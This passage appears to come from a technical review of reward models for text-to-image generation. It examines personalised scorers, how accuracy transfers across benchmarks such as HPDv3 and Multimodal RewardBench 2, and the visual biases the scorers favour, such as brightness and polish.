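Here s_A and s_B are the images' lists of 50 scores, G is a list of weights common to all users, and b is the user's deviation from G. Fitting maximises the probability of the user's past choices, minus a penalty on the size of b. When a user has made few choices, the penalty keeps their weights close to G.

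In an invented example with two dimensions, suppose A scores 0.6 higher than B on colour and 0.7 lower on detail. If both dimensions have the common weight of 1, the gap is −0.1, and the model predicts that 48% of people prefer A. If one user's choices raise the colour weight to 1.8 and lower the detail weight to 0.7, the gap becomes 0.59, and the model predicts a 64% chance that this user prefers A.

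Bai and colleagues tested personal weights on the 631 users with the most choices in Pick-a-Pic's training set, holding out 50 pairs from each. Average accuracy was 77.1% with personal weights and 69.5% with the same weights for everyone. They also grouped users by how many choices were left for fitting, from 11–20 to more than 60. Personal weights added 5.5 to 7.9 points in every group, so even 11–20 choices were enough for a substantial gain.

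Some of the improvement came from retraining the shared scorer rather than from personal weights. Bai and colleagues alternated between fitting the weights and retraining the scorer on the same users' choices. With the same weights for every user, retraining alone raised accuracy from 65.9% to 69.5%.

The reported gain from personal weights may also be overstated, because the test set is described as held-out pairs rather than whole held-out prompts. Consecutive comparisons in Pick-a-Pic often share an image, so the same image can appear in both the fitting and test pairs. Weights that favour an image because it won earlier would help predict its next win, even if they did not reflect the user's taste in other images. Holding out every comparison for a prompt would test this. The experiment also includes no new users, and people who made more than 60 choices may be more consistent than casual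 visitors.

The personal reward can also guide a generator without retraining it. Bai and colleagues adjusted the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 30 small steps to raise a user's predicted reward. GPT-5.5 rated the resulting images a better fit for the user than the original generator's images in 63.0% of comparisons. However, it based its ratings on a profile it had written from ten of the user's past choices, and the users never saw the images.

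### Inferring criteria from a few examples

Users could state their criteria, as with DyCoRM, but many find their taste hard to describe. Two vision-language models from late 2025 instead infer the criteria from a user's past choices.

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) introduces PIGReward, which uses two networks. The first generates a written explanation of why a user preferred each image they chose earlier. The second uses these explanations to derive criteria for a new pair of images, scores both images on each criterion and adds up the scores. Adding a user requires no further training.

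Lee and colleagues also created PIGBench, with rankings from 75 user records. Each set has four images that interpret a short prompt in different ways, and they removed sets that seemed unlikely to divide opinion. PIGReward reached 84.9% accuracy on PIGBench, compared with 67.9% for UnifiedReward, the best model without access to past choices. The accuracies in the main PIGBench results are all consistent with a test of only 53 comparisons, so the margin of error on the 84.9% would be about 10 points.

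PIGReward's accuracy on Pick-a-Pic was 63.8%. Lee and colleagues report only 51.0% for PickScore, compared with 70.5% on its original test set, and 6.7% for HPS v2 without ties, which is far below random guessing. These results suggest a problem with how they scored the older models, so the comparison can't show that PIGReward is better.

*PreferThinker* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a user's taste using five fixed qualities: art style, colour, detail, medium and saturation. The model first predicts what the user likes and dislikes on each, then scores two new images against this profile. It learned from simulated users with randomly assigned profiles. An image generator made their images from prompts that included words from the profiles.

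| Scorer | Simulated users | Real users from Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|
| PreferThinker | 92.0–96.6% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o with the user's past choices | 80.4–94.2% | 65.7% |
| PickScore | 48.4–56.4% | 67.9% |

The simulation makes personalisation look much more effective than it is for real users. Simulated users never change their minds, and their choices depend on the same qualities the model uses. Their tastes are also random, so they have little in common for a shared score to capture. Most real users dislike distorted hands and missing objects, which PickScore can learn from other people's choices.

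Each Pick-a-Pic label is one user's choice between images for their own prompt, although Xu, Zhou and colleagues argue that the labels reflect general preferences. If a shared score predicts those choices best, general preferences may account for much of what users choose. However, PickScore had the advantage of training on Pick-a-Pic, and Xu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic profiles may miss subtler tastes.

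In *PrefGen*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a vision-language model's internal vectors contain information about the user. They trained simple classifiers on these vectors, one to distinguish liked from disliked images and another to identify which of 300 users a history belonged to. The best identification accuracy was 6.3%, about 19 times the 0.33% expected by chance. The vectors therefore contain some information about individuals, but recognising someone's history is different from predicting their next choice. For example, a history full of castles could identify a user who often asks for castles without showing which castle image they would prefer.

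PrefGen then feeds these vectors to an image generator. On 136 simulated users who were not in the training data, PrefGen scored 81.9 for matching the user's taste, as measured by its own classifier, and an older method, IP-Adapter, scored 81.7. On 100 sets of choices from 38 real users, PrefGen scored 76.8, and the next best method scored 69.4. The classifier and the generator's user vectors come from the same vision-language model, so they may share its mistakes. Fifteen design experts preferred PrefGen's images in more than 63% of comparisons with each competing method, but they were guessing another person's taste from examples.

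### How much of the gap does personalisation close?

Models have probably learned very little of new users' personal taste so far. If the maximum of 78% to 82% estimated from repeated ratings applied to PAMELA, its predictor would have closed about an eighth of the gap between HPSv3 and a perfect model of each person. That assumes the whole two-point lead over HPSv3 came from personalisation, which the test without user vectors contradicts. The estimated maximum also comes from different images and people. PAMELA's images are probably closer to one another in quality, which would make people's ratings less consistent and lower the maximum.

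Tests on known users offer better evidence, with a gain of 2.0 points in PAMELA and 7.6 points in Bai and colleagues' test, although shared images may have inflated the second figure. Neither experiment measured how often users would repeat their own choices, so we can't tell how much learnable taste remains.

Some of the remaining gap isn't personal. HPSv3 and PAMELA's predictor without user information both ordered only about 68% of pairs correctly when the target was each image's average rating, in which individual tastes and errors partly cancel out. A better shared score could improve on this. Researchers could also use PAMELA's data for a stricter test of personalisation, by checking whether a personal model predicts each person's choices better than the average rating from everyone else does. A model that passed would have learned something about the individual.

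### When a shared score is the better choice

A shared score is better for ranking generators because it applies the same standard to every image. With personal scores, the ranking depends on which users the researchers include, and it can change as those users make more choices. A shared score also works for someone with no record of past choices, and it doesn't require a developer to store such records. Bai and colleagues warn that both past choices and fitted weights could reveal sensitive information.

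Personal scores make more sense for best-of-n selection, where one person will use the result. If two users consistently want opposite things from the same prompt, any shared score will be wrong for one of them. Critics argue that relying on shared scores also narrows the range of art that generators produce.

The extra computation depends on the method. PreferThinker takes 0.8 seconds per judgment even without writing out its reasoning, and it has to judge the images again for each user. Bai and colleagues' scorer computes an image's 50 scores once, and each user's reward is then a different weighted sum of those scores. Their method also combines common and personal preferences. A new user starts with the common weights G, and the personal deviation b grows only as far as that user's choices support it.

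## How well do the scores predict judgments from other datasets?

Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy on held-out judgments from its own dataset. In that test, the annotators' instructions, the types of prompt and most of the generators are the same as in training. Users apply the model to other prompts and to images from newer generators, so its accuracy on other datasets better predicts how well it will work for them.

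### Eight scorers on four test sets

When Ma and colleagues introduced HPSv3, they compared it with seven other scorers on four test sets. The last row is added here.

| Scorer | HPD v2 | HPDv3 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | 65.1% | 48.6% | 60.8% | 57.1% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 76.8% | 59.9% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
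| HPS v1 | 77.6% | 63.8% | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| HPS v2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| MPS | 83.5% | 64.3% | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 56.8% | 50% |

The model released with a dataset usually ranks first or close to first on that dataset. PickScore beats every other model except HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv3 leads by 11 points on HPDv3. ImageReward is the exception, scoring below HPS v2, HPSv3 and MPS on its own test. HPSv3 has the highest figure in three columns, but its training data included pairs from all four datasets.

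PickScore drops from 79.8% on HPD v2 to 65.6% on HPDv3, and MPS drops from 83.5% to 64.3%. Neither model was trained on either dataset, so neither had a training advantage on HPD v2, and the drops mainly show that HPDv3 is a harder test. Even HPSv3, which was trained on both, falls by 8.5 points. CLIP does slightly worse than guessing on HPDv3, which is probably not due to chance because the test set has 14,400 judgments.

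HPS v2 beats PickScore by 3.5 points on HPD v2, the dataset it was trained on, but the two are almost equal on HPDv3, even though HPDv3 reuses many of HPD v2's prompts.

Comparing figures across columns can be misleading because the chance level is higher on Pick-a-Pic. PickScore gets 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic and 65.6% on HPDv3, but it is further above chance on HPDv3 (15.6 points, compared with 13.7).

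### Why a scorer that ignores the prompt does well on HPD v2

The aesthetic predictor is 2.8 points more accurate than ImageReward on HPD v2. A scorer can get many pairs in that test right from appearance alone, because the generators differ greatly in quality and the annotators were told to give appearance a lot of weight.

The predictor does much worse on the ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic datasets, where all the images come from Stable Diffusion and its variants. The ImageReward model may do relatively badly on HPD v2 because it was trained only on Stable Diffusion images, few of which were as poor as other generators' images can be.

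High accuracy on HPD v2 doesn't show that a reward model can tell whether an image matches its prompt, or that it can choose between two similar images.

### How much does training on the same dataset help?

The eight scorers differ in size and design as well as training data. To isolate the effect of the data, Ma and colleagues trained models with HPSv3's design, each on a single older dataset.

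| Training data | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% |
| HPD v2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% |
| HPSv3's full mixture | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% |

Among the first three versions, the one trained on the matching dataset always does best. It leads the other two by about 2 points on HPD v2, 3 to 4.5 on ImageReward and 6 on Pick-a-Pic. The model could be learning the annotators' priorities, the usual style of prompt or the look of particular generators, and the experiment can't separate these possibilities. The effect is smallest on HPD v2, probably because so many of its pairs are easy that any large set of preferences is enough to train on.

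A larger network can also help a model transfer to other datasets, but it didn't do so with every training dataset. The version trained on Pick-a-Pic has about 7 billion parameters, far more than PickScore, but its accuracy is within a point of PickScore's on all four test sets. The version trained on ImageReward's data is only 0.4 points better than the original ImageReward on that dataset's own test, but 3.3 points better on Pick-a-Pic, 6.5 on HPD v2 and 4.8 on HPDv3.

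### Repeated figures and small differences

Many of these numbers reappear in later papers, which probably reused them rather than measuring them again. Qian and colleagues list the same eight scorers on the same four test sets, and all 32 accuracies match Ma and colleagues' to the last digit. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* gives the same HPDv3 figures for PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3.

Separate measurements of the same model can also differ. PickScore's accuracy on ImageReward's test is 61.6% in Ma and colleagues' table but 62.9% in another published comparison. Both figures should describe the same model on the same pairs, so the size of the test set can't explain the gap, but differences in how researchers resize images, handle ties or prepare the test data might. A lead of about one point is therefore weak evidence that one scorer is better when the figures come from different papers.

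### Multimodal RewardBench 2: newer images and harder pairs

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested scorers on images from more recent generators, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs. The prompts come from five existing benchmarks and test abilities such as composition, reasoning and writing legible text.

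Hu and colleagues deliberately made the test difficult. Nine vision-language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5, first compared each pair in both orders. If at least 90% of these judgments agreed, the researchers discarded the pair as too easy. Three professional annotators then compared the remaining images on a seven-point scale, without knowing which generator had made them. The researchers dropped pairs on which the annotators differed widely or had no clear preference, which left about half. Annotators agreed on 95.3% of the final text-to-image pairs, so human disagreement can explain only a small part of a scorer's errors.

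*Auto-Rubric as Reward* lists results on Multimodal RewardBench 2 next to results on HPDv3. Most of its Multimodal RewardBench 2 figures, shown below, match those reported by Hu and colleagues, but it adds figures for UnifiedReward-Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Scorer | HPDv3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 54.0% | −4.6 |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 58.6% | −7.0 |
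| UnifiedReward | 66.0% | 59.8% | −6.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Thinking | 68.1% | 66.0% | −2.1 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 60.2% | −16.7 |
| GPT-5 | 72.4% | 70.5% | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 75.1% | −1.5 |

HPSv3 loses almost all of its lead over PickScore. The remaining gap of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance, since each figure is based on 1,000 pairs and has a margin of error of about 3 points. HPS v2 scores 54.7%, only a little better than guessing. The general models, which were given no extra training on preferences between generated images, do almost as well here as they do on HPDv3.

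Hu and colleagues suggest that the reward models do badly because several were trained on images from older generators, such as Stable Diffusion 2.1. That is probably part of the explanation, but HPSv3 scores almost the same as PickScore, even though only HPSv3's training data included images from FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model's output probabilities to measure how well an image matches its prompt, reaches 58.3% without any preference training.

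Preference training still helps. UnifiedReward scores 59.8%, compared with 50.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model it started from. But Qwen3-VL-32B, a better general model, scores 64.1% without such training.

In more than half of the pairs, both images came from the same generator, as they usually do in best-of-n selection. These pairs were harder even for the best judges.

| Judge | Different generators | Same generator |
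|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.7% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.6% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71.0% | 59.1% |

Hu and colleagues give this breakdown only for the five best judges, so it doesn't show how PickScore or HPSv3 compare on these pairs.

They also asked judges the same question up to nine times and took the majority answer. Across all four kinds of task in the benchmark, this raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Voting should have removed many of the judges' errors if they were mostly random, so a judge seems to make largely the same errors each time.

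The filter complicates comparisons between general models. It removed pairs that were easy for GPT-5 and eight other models, but Gemini 3 Pro was not one of the nine. This may explain some of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 (74.4% against 70.5%).

### Why HPSv3 and GPT-5 change places

Qian and colleagues report the opposite order. In their table, HPSv3 averages 76.1% across ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic, HPD v2 and HPDv3, and GPT-5 averages 62.9%. The HPSv3 average is slightly wrong. Its four figures average 75.5%, which still leaves a gap of 12.6 points. Other averages in the table are also wrong. For example, PickScore's is listed as 65.7%, but its four figures average 69.4%.

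Much of HPSv3's lead comes from having trained on data from all four datasets, while GPT-5 received only an instruction to compare the images. Ma and colleagues' experiments with one dataset at a time allow a rough estimate of this effect. Replacing each HPSv3 figure with the average for versions trained on a different dataset gives 61.8%, 64.4%, 80.4% and 65.0%, or 67.9% overall. This removes 7.6 points of the 12.6-point gap, but probably overcorrects because those versions also had less training data.

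The GPT-5 figures also look too low. On HPDv3, Qian and colleagues report 65.8%, but *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports 72.4%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures are 59.1% and 67.2%. Qian and colleagues asked each model to reply with only "A" or "B", and Auto-Rubric averaged the results over both image orders, so the prompt's wording and position bias could both contribute to the differences. If GPT-5's other three results were also 6.6 points too low, its average would be about 69.5%, slightly higher than the adjusted figure for HPSv3.

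Another problem makes the table's results for general models hard to trust. Qian and colleagues report accuracy and Cohen's kappa for eight general models on four datasets, and in all 32 cases kappa is exactly 0.030 lower than accuracy, which real measurements would not produce. If the two answers were equally common, GPT-5's accuracy of 57.4% on ImageReward's test would give a kappa of about 0.15, but the table gives 0.544.

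Auto-Rubric's results show the same reversal without relying on those figures. HPSv3 leads GPT-5 by 4.5 points on HPDv3, whose training data it learned from, and trails by 10.3 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Training gives HPSv3 information that GPT-5 lacks about HPDv3's typical prompts, generators and annotators, but this information is less useful on a different benchmark.

The age of the images is probably not the main cause. Qian and colleagues' test set also uses recent generators, including GPT-Image-1 and Imagen 4, and HPSv3 predicts overall preference there more accurately than GPT-5 (73.2% versus 65.5%). This comparison has the same weaknesses as their other GPT-5 results, but HPSv3's accuracy is high for a dataset it had not trained on. Qian and colleagues' prompts describe visible scenes in detail, and their pairs include many clear preferences. Hu and colleagues removed the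 easy pairs and used prompts that often require reasoning or exact text, which may suit a general model better.

### GenAI-Bench and MJ-Bench

*HPSv3++* reports 86.7% on HPDv3, 9.8 points more than HPSv3, and 76.3% on GenAI-Bench, 5.5 points more. The smaller gain on GenAI-Bench is better evidence of general improvement, because HPSv3++ was trained on HPDv3's data.

Two benchmarks share the name GenAI-Bench. Jin and colleagues credit one to Jiang and colleagues (2024) and list it among benchmarks for reward models. Hu and colleagues used the other, by Li and colleagues (2024), to evaluate images that different judges had selected. The HPSv3++ figure measures preference prediction, so it presumably refers to the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues. GenAI-Bench scores from different papers are comparable only if they come from the same benchmark.

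For *RubricRM* (2026), three experts rejudged GenAI-Bench pairs, and the new set, GenAI-Bench-Verified, keeps only those on which all three agreed with the original label. As with HPDv3, dropping disputed pairs makes the test easier, so accuracy on the verified set is not comparable with accuracy on the original.

MJ-Bench (2024) was an earlier attempt to test judges of generated images on more than overall preference. Its preference data covers text-image alignment, safety, image quality and social bias, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). PickScore and the HPS models learned mainly from choices about how good images looked and how well they matched their prompts, so poor results on safety or bias would not necessarily mean that they predict those choices badly.

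### Ranking generators is easier than choosing images

Ma and colleagues also tested how well the scorers rank whole generators. They used 12,000 prompts and eleven generators, and measured the agreement with human rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of generators and d is the difference between a generator's two ranks. The table compares this correlation with pairwise accuracy.

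| Scorer | Correlation over generators | Accuracy on HPDv3 | Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.30 | 48.6% | 51.0% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 0.76 | 59.9% | not tested |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| PickScore | 0.81 | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| HPS v2 | 0.87 | 65.3% | 54.7% |
| HPSv3 | 0.94 | 76.9% | 60.2% |

HPS v2 ranks the generators well but is only slightly better than guessing on the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. Much of this difference arises because the rankings average over many prompts. Suppose a scorer gives a higher score to the better generator's image on just 55% of prompts. Over 1,000 unrelated prompts, the probability that this generator wins more often than it loses is still above 99.9%. But someone using the same scorer to choose between two images for one prompt would get the worse one 45% of the time.

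The choice of generators and human judges also affects how well a score correlates with human judgments. PickScore's correlation was 0.917 on nine generator versions judged by human raters, but 0.790 on the 45 combinations that Kirstain and colleagues ranked from real users' choices. FID's correlation on the same nine versions was −0.900.

### What a correlation over eleven generators can show

A ranking with a correlation of 0.94 can still lead someone to choose the wrong generator. If a scorer moved the best of eleven generators to fourth place and kept the others in order, Σd² would be 12 and the correlation would still be 0.945. The averages at the top of the HPSv3 ranking are also close, with 10.55 for Kolors, 10.43 for FLUX.1-dev, 10.27 for Playground v2.5 and 10.26 for Infinity.

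Stable Diffusion 2.0 averages −0.24, far below the next lowest score of 5.31. Including one very weak generator makes the test easier for every scorer. A scorer that correctly placed the worst generator and ordered the other ten at random would have an average correlation of 0.25, not much lower than CLIP's 0.30.

If the eleven generators were a random sample of all generators, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.78 to 0.98 for HPSv3, 0.57 to 0.97 for HPS v2 and −0.37 to 0.76 for CLIP. The results therefore can't establish that HPSv3 would rank new generators better than HPS v2 would. More prompts would make each generator's average more precise, but narrowing the intervals much would require more generators.

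The sample may be even smaller than it appears. Ma and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, as 0.8222 for HPSv3. Without ties, eleven generators can't produce that value, because they make 55 pairs. Ten generators make 45 pairs, and 37/45 rounds to 0.8222, so the calculation may have left one generator out.

HPSv3 also had an advantage in this test. Its training data included images from seven of the eleven generators, so it had already learned from people's choices between images from some of them.

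How accurately ImageReward ranks generators can depend a lot on which generators are tested. In Xu and colleagues' test, it ranked six generators in the same order as people did. This was probably not luck, since a random ranking would have only a 1 in 720 chance of matching. But on Ma and colleagues' newer and larger set of generators, its correlation was 0.77, about the same as the aesthetic predictor's.

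The evidence that accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 predicts practical usefulness also comes from a small sample. Hu and colleagues compared the accuracy of seven judges with the quality of the outputs each judge chose in best-of-n selection, and found correlations above 0.8 on every task. With seven judges, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.8 runs from about 0.1 to 0.97. All seven were general vision-language models, so the result may not hold for reward models such as PickScore and HPSv3.

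## Which visual traits do the scores reward, whatever the prompt asks?

A reward model can predict many human choices correctly and still score images higher for a trait the prompt never mentioned, such as bright colour. Researchers can test for such a bias by changing one trait of an image, keeping the rest fixed and checking whether the score changes. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) used software to edit 100 pictures of faces, changing one of 40 attributes at a time at four strengths, and measured how closely the strength of each edit correlated with the score.

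*Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a black-and-white image, but HPSv3 scores a colour image higher.

Neither test shows where a bias comes from. To find out, researchers have to look for the same trait in the raters' choices. If raters usually chose the brighter image, a model that favours bright images has learned their taste correctly. If they didn't, the bias came from the starting network or from training.

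### Brightness, composition and colour

In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked part of a picture to match a prompt. They used two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, and nine scorers, including PickScore, HPS v2 and HPSv3. The generator made 16 versions of each masked picture, and the researchers paired the versions that a scorer rated highest and lowest. They then trained the generator on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes results like the winner more likely and results like the loser less likely. After this training, any trait that the scorer favours should become more common in the generator's pictures.

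Training on HPS v2's picks led to bright, detailed pictures with vivid colours, while training on PickScore's picks led to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. Shen and colleagues based this on examples they had looked at. In an extension of the study, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), two vision-language models rated the pictures. The table shows how much higher the HPS v2 version scored than the PickScore version.

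| Generator | Judge | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | GPT-4 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| BrushNet | Qwen3-VL | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | GPT-4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Qwen3-VL | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The judges agree on the direction every time, but GPT-4's gaps for BrushNet are three to five times as large as Qwen3-VL's, and the gaps for FLUX.1 Fill are small. The ratings also leave out the original generators, so it is unclear whether PickScore favours dim pictures or only lacks HPS v2's preference for bright ones. For some experiments, the researchers tuned the training settings separately for each scorer, and BrushNet's learning rate was 100 times higher for HPS v2 than for PickScore. If the rated pictures came from those versions, the HPS v2 version may simply have moved further from the original.

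To find the source of the difference, Yuan and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs from each model's training dataset and had GPT-4 rate the images on the same three traits. The table shows the average rating of the winning images minus that of the losing images.

| Dataset | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v2 (used for HPS v2) | 1.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Pick-a-Pic (used for PickScore) | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

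HPS v2's visual preferences therefore seem to come from its raters, whom Wu and colleagues told to put an image's appearance first. But the images in an HPD v2 pair often differ in quality. Raters may have chosen the better-drawn image, which also happened to be more vivid, and HPS v2 could have learned to reward both drawing quality and vividness.

Yuan and colleagues think the Pick-a-Pic figures explain PickScore's opposite preference. But the gaps are so close to zero that a model trained on this data would learn to ignore these traits, not to score dim and muted pictures higher. If PickScore does score them higher, the preference probably came from CLIP or from the training process rather than the users' choices.

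### Why averaging several scorers helped

The harm a bias does depends on the generator. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 score the filled-in pictures out of 100 for appearance, coherence and match with the prompt. These are the averages on BrushBench, one of their two benchmarks.

| Scorer that picked the training pairs | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 79.4 | 83.9 |
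| HPS v2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Average rank over all nine scorers | 82.2 | 84.6 |

BrushNet's pictures are already vivid, and training on HPS v2's picks made them garish. FLUX.1 Fill's pictures are plainer, so the model gained more from training on HPS v2's picks than on PickScore's, although all its results are within a point of each other. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but it agreed with volunteers on 86% of 500 pairs, compared with 82% for HPS v2 and 80% for PickScore.

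For the last row, each scorer ranked the 16 versions, and the researchers averaged the ranks. The versions with the best and worst averages formed the training pair. This invented example uses three pictures and two scorers.

| Picture | Rank from HPS v2 | Rank from PickScore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Muted | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Averaging the two scorers' ranks largely cancels their opposite biases, so the most balanced image ranks highest. Using ranks instead of raw scores also keeps a scorer with a wide range of scores from dominating the average. In GPT-4's evaluation, the average never beat the best single scorer, but it came within 0.7 points of it on both generators and both benchmarks, so a developer who doesn't know which scorer suits a generator loses little by averaging.

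Averaging can't remove a bias that all the scorers share. Yuan and colleagues found signs that generators were still exploiting such biases, so they tried dropping the weakest scorer, weighting the others by their results and changing the training loss. The new loss makes the generator match the size as well as the direction of the gap between two averaged scores. GPT-4's marks rose by up to 1.6 points for FLUX.1 Fill and up to 0.7 for BrushNet, though the BrushNet gain is less than the reported standard deviation of 0.9. The new loss also amplified some shared biases, so to offset this the researchers gave more weight to CLIP and another network, neither of which was trained on preferences.

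Scorers also often fail to penalize visible defects. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing scorers on 202 pairs in which only one image had visible defects. HPS v2 scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs and the LAION aesthetic predictor in 42%. ImageReward did best, at 68% with ties counted as half. The networks probably detect defects poorly, especially in images shrunk to 224 pixels. They are less likely to have learned to overlook defects from raters, since the instructions for both ImageReward and HPD v2 told annotators to mark defects down.

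### Do images with richer detail score lower?

HPS v2 rewards detail, which seems to conflict with what Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a scoring paradox in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*. They argue that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give lower scores to richly detailed images, even though people prefer them. To show this, they had a language model add visual detail to short prompts and generated images from both versions. The table gives the average scores for images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

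| Scorer | Images from short prompts | Images from expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| BLIP (matching score) | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPS v2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 6.555 | 6.780 |

CLIP's and BLIP's scores clearly fall, but HPS v2's and PickScore's barely change. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, PickScore's drop of 0.022 would lower the predicted preference for the detailed image from 50% to 49.5%. The paradox therefore mainly affects CLIP and BLIP, and training on people's choices seems to have removed most of it.

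The explanation Ba and colleagues propose is that an image always holds more than its text says. They divide the information in an image v into a part it shares with the text t and a part that only the image has:

I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v | t).

They then approximate CLIP's score as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v)).

Suppose the prompt holds 10 units of information. A plain image shares 8 of them and has 8 more of its own, so its total information I(v) is 16 and its score is 8/√(10 × 16), or 0.63. A richer image shares 9 units and has 27 more of its own, so its score is 9/√(10 × 36), or 0.47, even though it matches the prompt better.

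The formula is best read as an analogy, because CLIP compares two vectors and doesn't compute any of these quantities. A lower score may also be correct, since someone who asked for a cat may not want the candlelit library that a language model added.

Ba and colleagues trained two replacement scores on groups of three images: the image a Pick-a-Pic user rejected, the one the user chose, and a new one made from an expanded prompt. The first score, ICT (image-contained-text), measures how fully an image covers its prompt. The new image automatically gets a target of 1. The target for the user's chosen image is

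min(CLIP similarity / θ, 1),

where θ is a threshold. The rejected image's target uses the same formula but can't exceed the chosen image's. With an invented θ of 0.30, a similarity of 0.24 gives a target of 0.8, while 0.30 and 0.36 both give 1. Once an image matches its prompt well enough, a higher similarity no longer raises the target, so a plain image can't gain an advantage by matching the words more closely.

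The second score, HP (high-preference), doesn't use the prompt, which makes it an aesthetic predictor. It is trained to score the chosen image above the rejected one, and the new image above the chosen one, by at least a set margin. The two scores can also be multiplied together. The table shows pairwise accuracy.

| Scorer | Users' choices in Pick-a-Pic | New image against the users' choice |
|---|---|---|
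| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPS v2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| ICT and HP multiplied | 66.4% | 100% |

The combined score's average accuracy is almost 10 points higher than PickScore's across these comparisons and a third comparison, between the new image and the rejected one. The lead comes entirely from pairs that include a new image, which Ba and colleagues labelled as best without asking people to judge. On the pairs that people did judge, PickScore is 8 points more accurate. The new scores' accuracy of 100% suggests that they learned to recognise the new images, which came from more recent generators. PickScore and HPS v2 also favoured the new image in most pairs, which is the opposite of what the paradox describes.

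Better evidence comes from a study in which ten annotators compared versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on 300 prompts. The version trained with HP beat the original 70.9% of the time, and the version trained with ICT won 56.2%. People evidently liked what HP training changed, but the study didn't separate detail from the training's other effects. The penalty for detail seems to come from how CLIP and BLIP learned to match images with captions, since no rater asked for it.

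### Prompts that ask for blur, ugliness or sadness

A preference for polish causes the most trouble when a user asks for something else. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a single standard of beauty overrides requests for unsettling or deliberately ugly pictures. To test this, they had a vision-language model rewrite 300 captions of everyday photographs to ask for traits that VisionReward's guidelines rate as bad, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Generators made one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt. Reward models then scored both images against the rewritten prompt.

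The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-235B judged which image followed the rewritten prompt better. Its ratings agreed closely with people's (kappa 0.80). The table shows how often each scorer picked the same image as Qwen3-VL-235B, and who judged the images the scorer was trained on.

| Scorer | Source of the preferences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | None | 96.5% |
| CLIP | None | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Users judging their own prompts | 85.1% |
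| HPS v1 | Users judging their own prompts | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Annotators | 76.2% |
| MPS | Annotators | 70.6% |
| HPS v2.1 | Annotators | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Mostly annotators | 38.1% |

CLIP and BLIP usually pick the right image, so the 2023 models built on them must have acquired most of the bias from preference training. The amount of bias seems to depend on whose preferences they learned. The two models trained on users' judgments of images generated from their own prompts did best, and the two most recent HPS models, whose annotators were told to put overall appearance first, did worst. The models also differ in size and design, so this pattern doesn't prove that the preference data caused the difference.

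The test is also one-sided, because the reported F1 scores imply that the image from the rewritten prompt was the right answer in roughly 90% or more of the pairs. A scorer that favoured ugly images would therefore do very well. Such a preference is unlikely to explain BLIP's result, but a fairer test would make the polished image the right answer in half the pairs.
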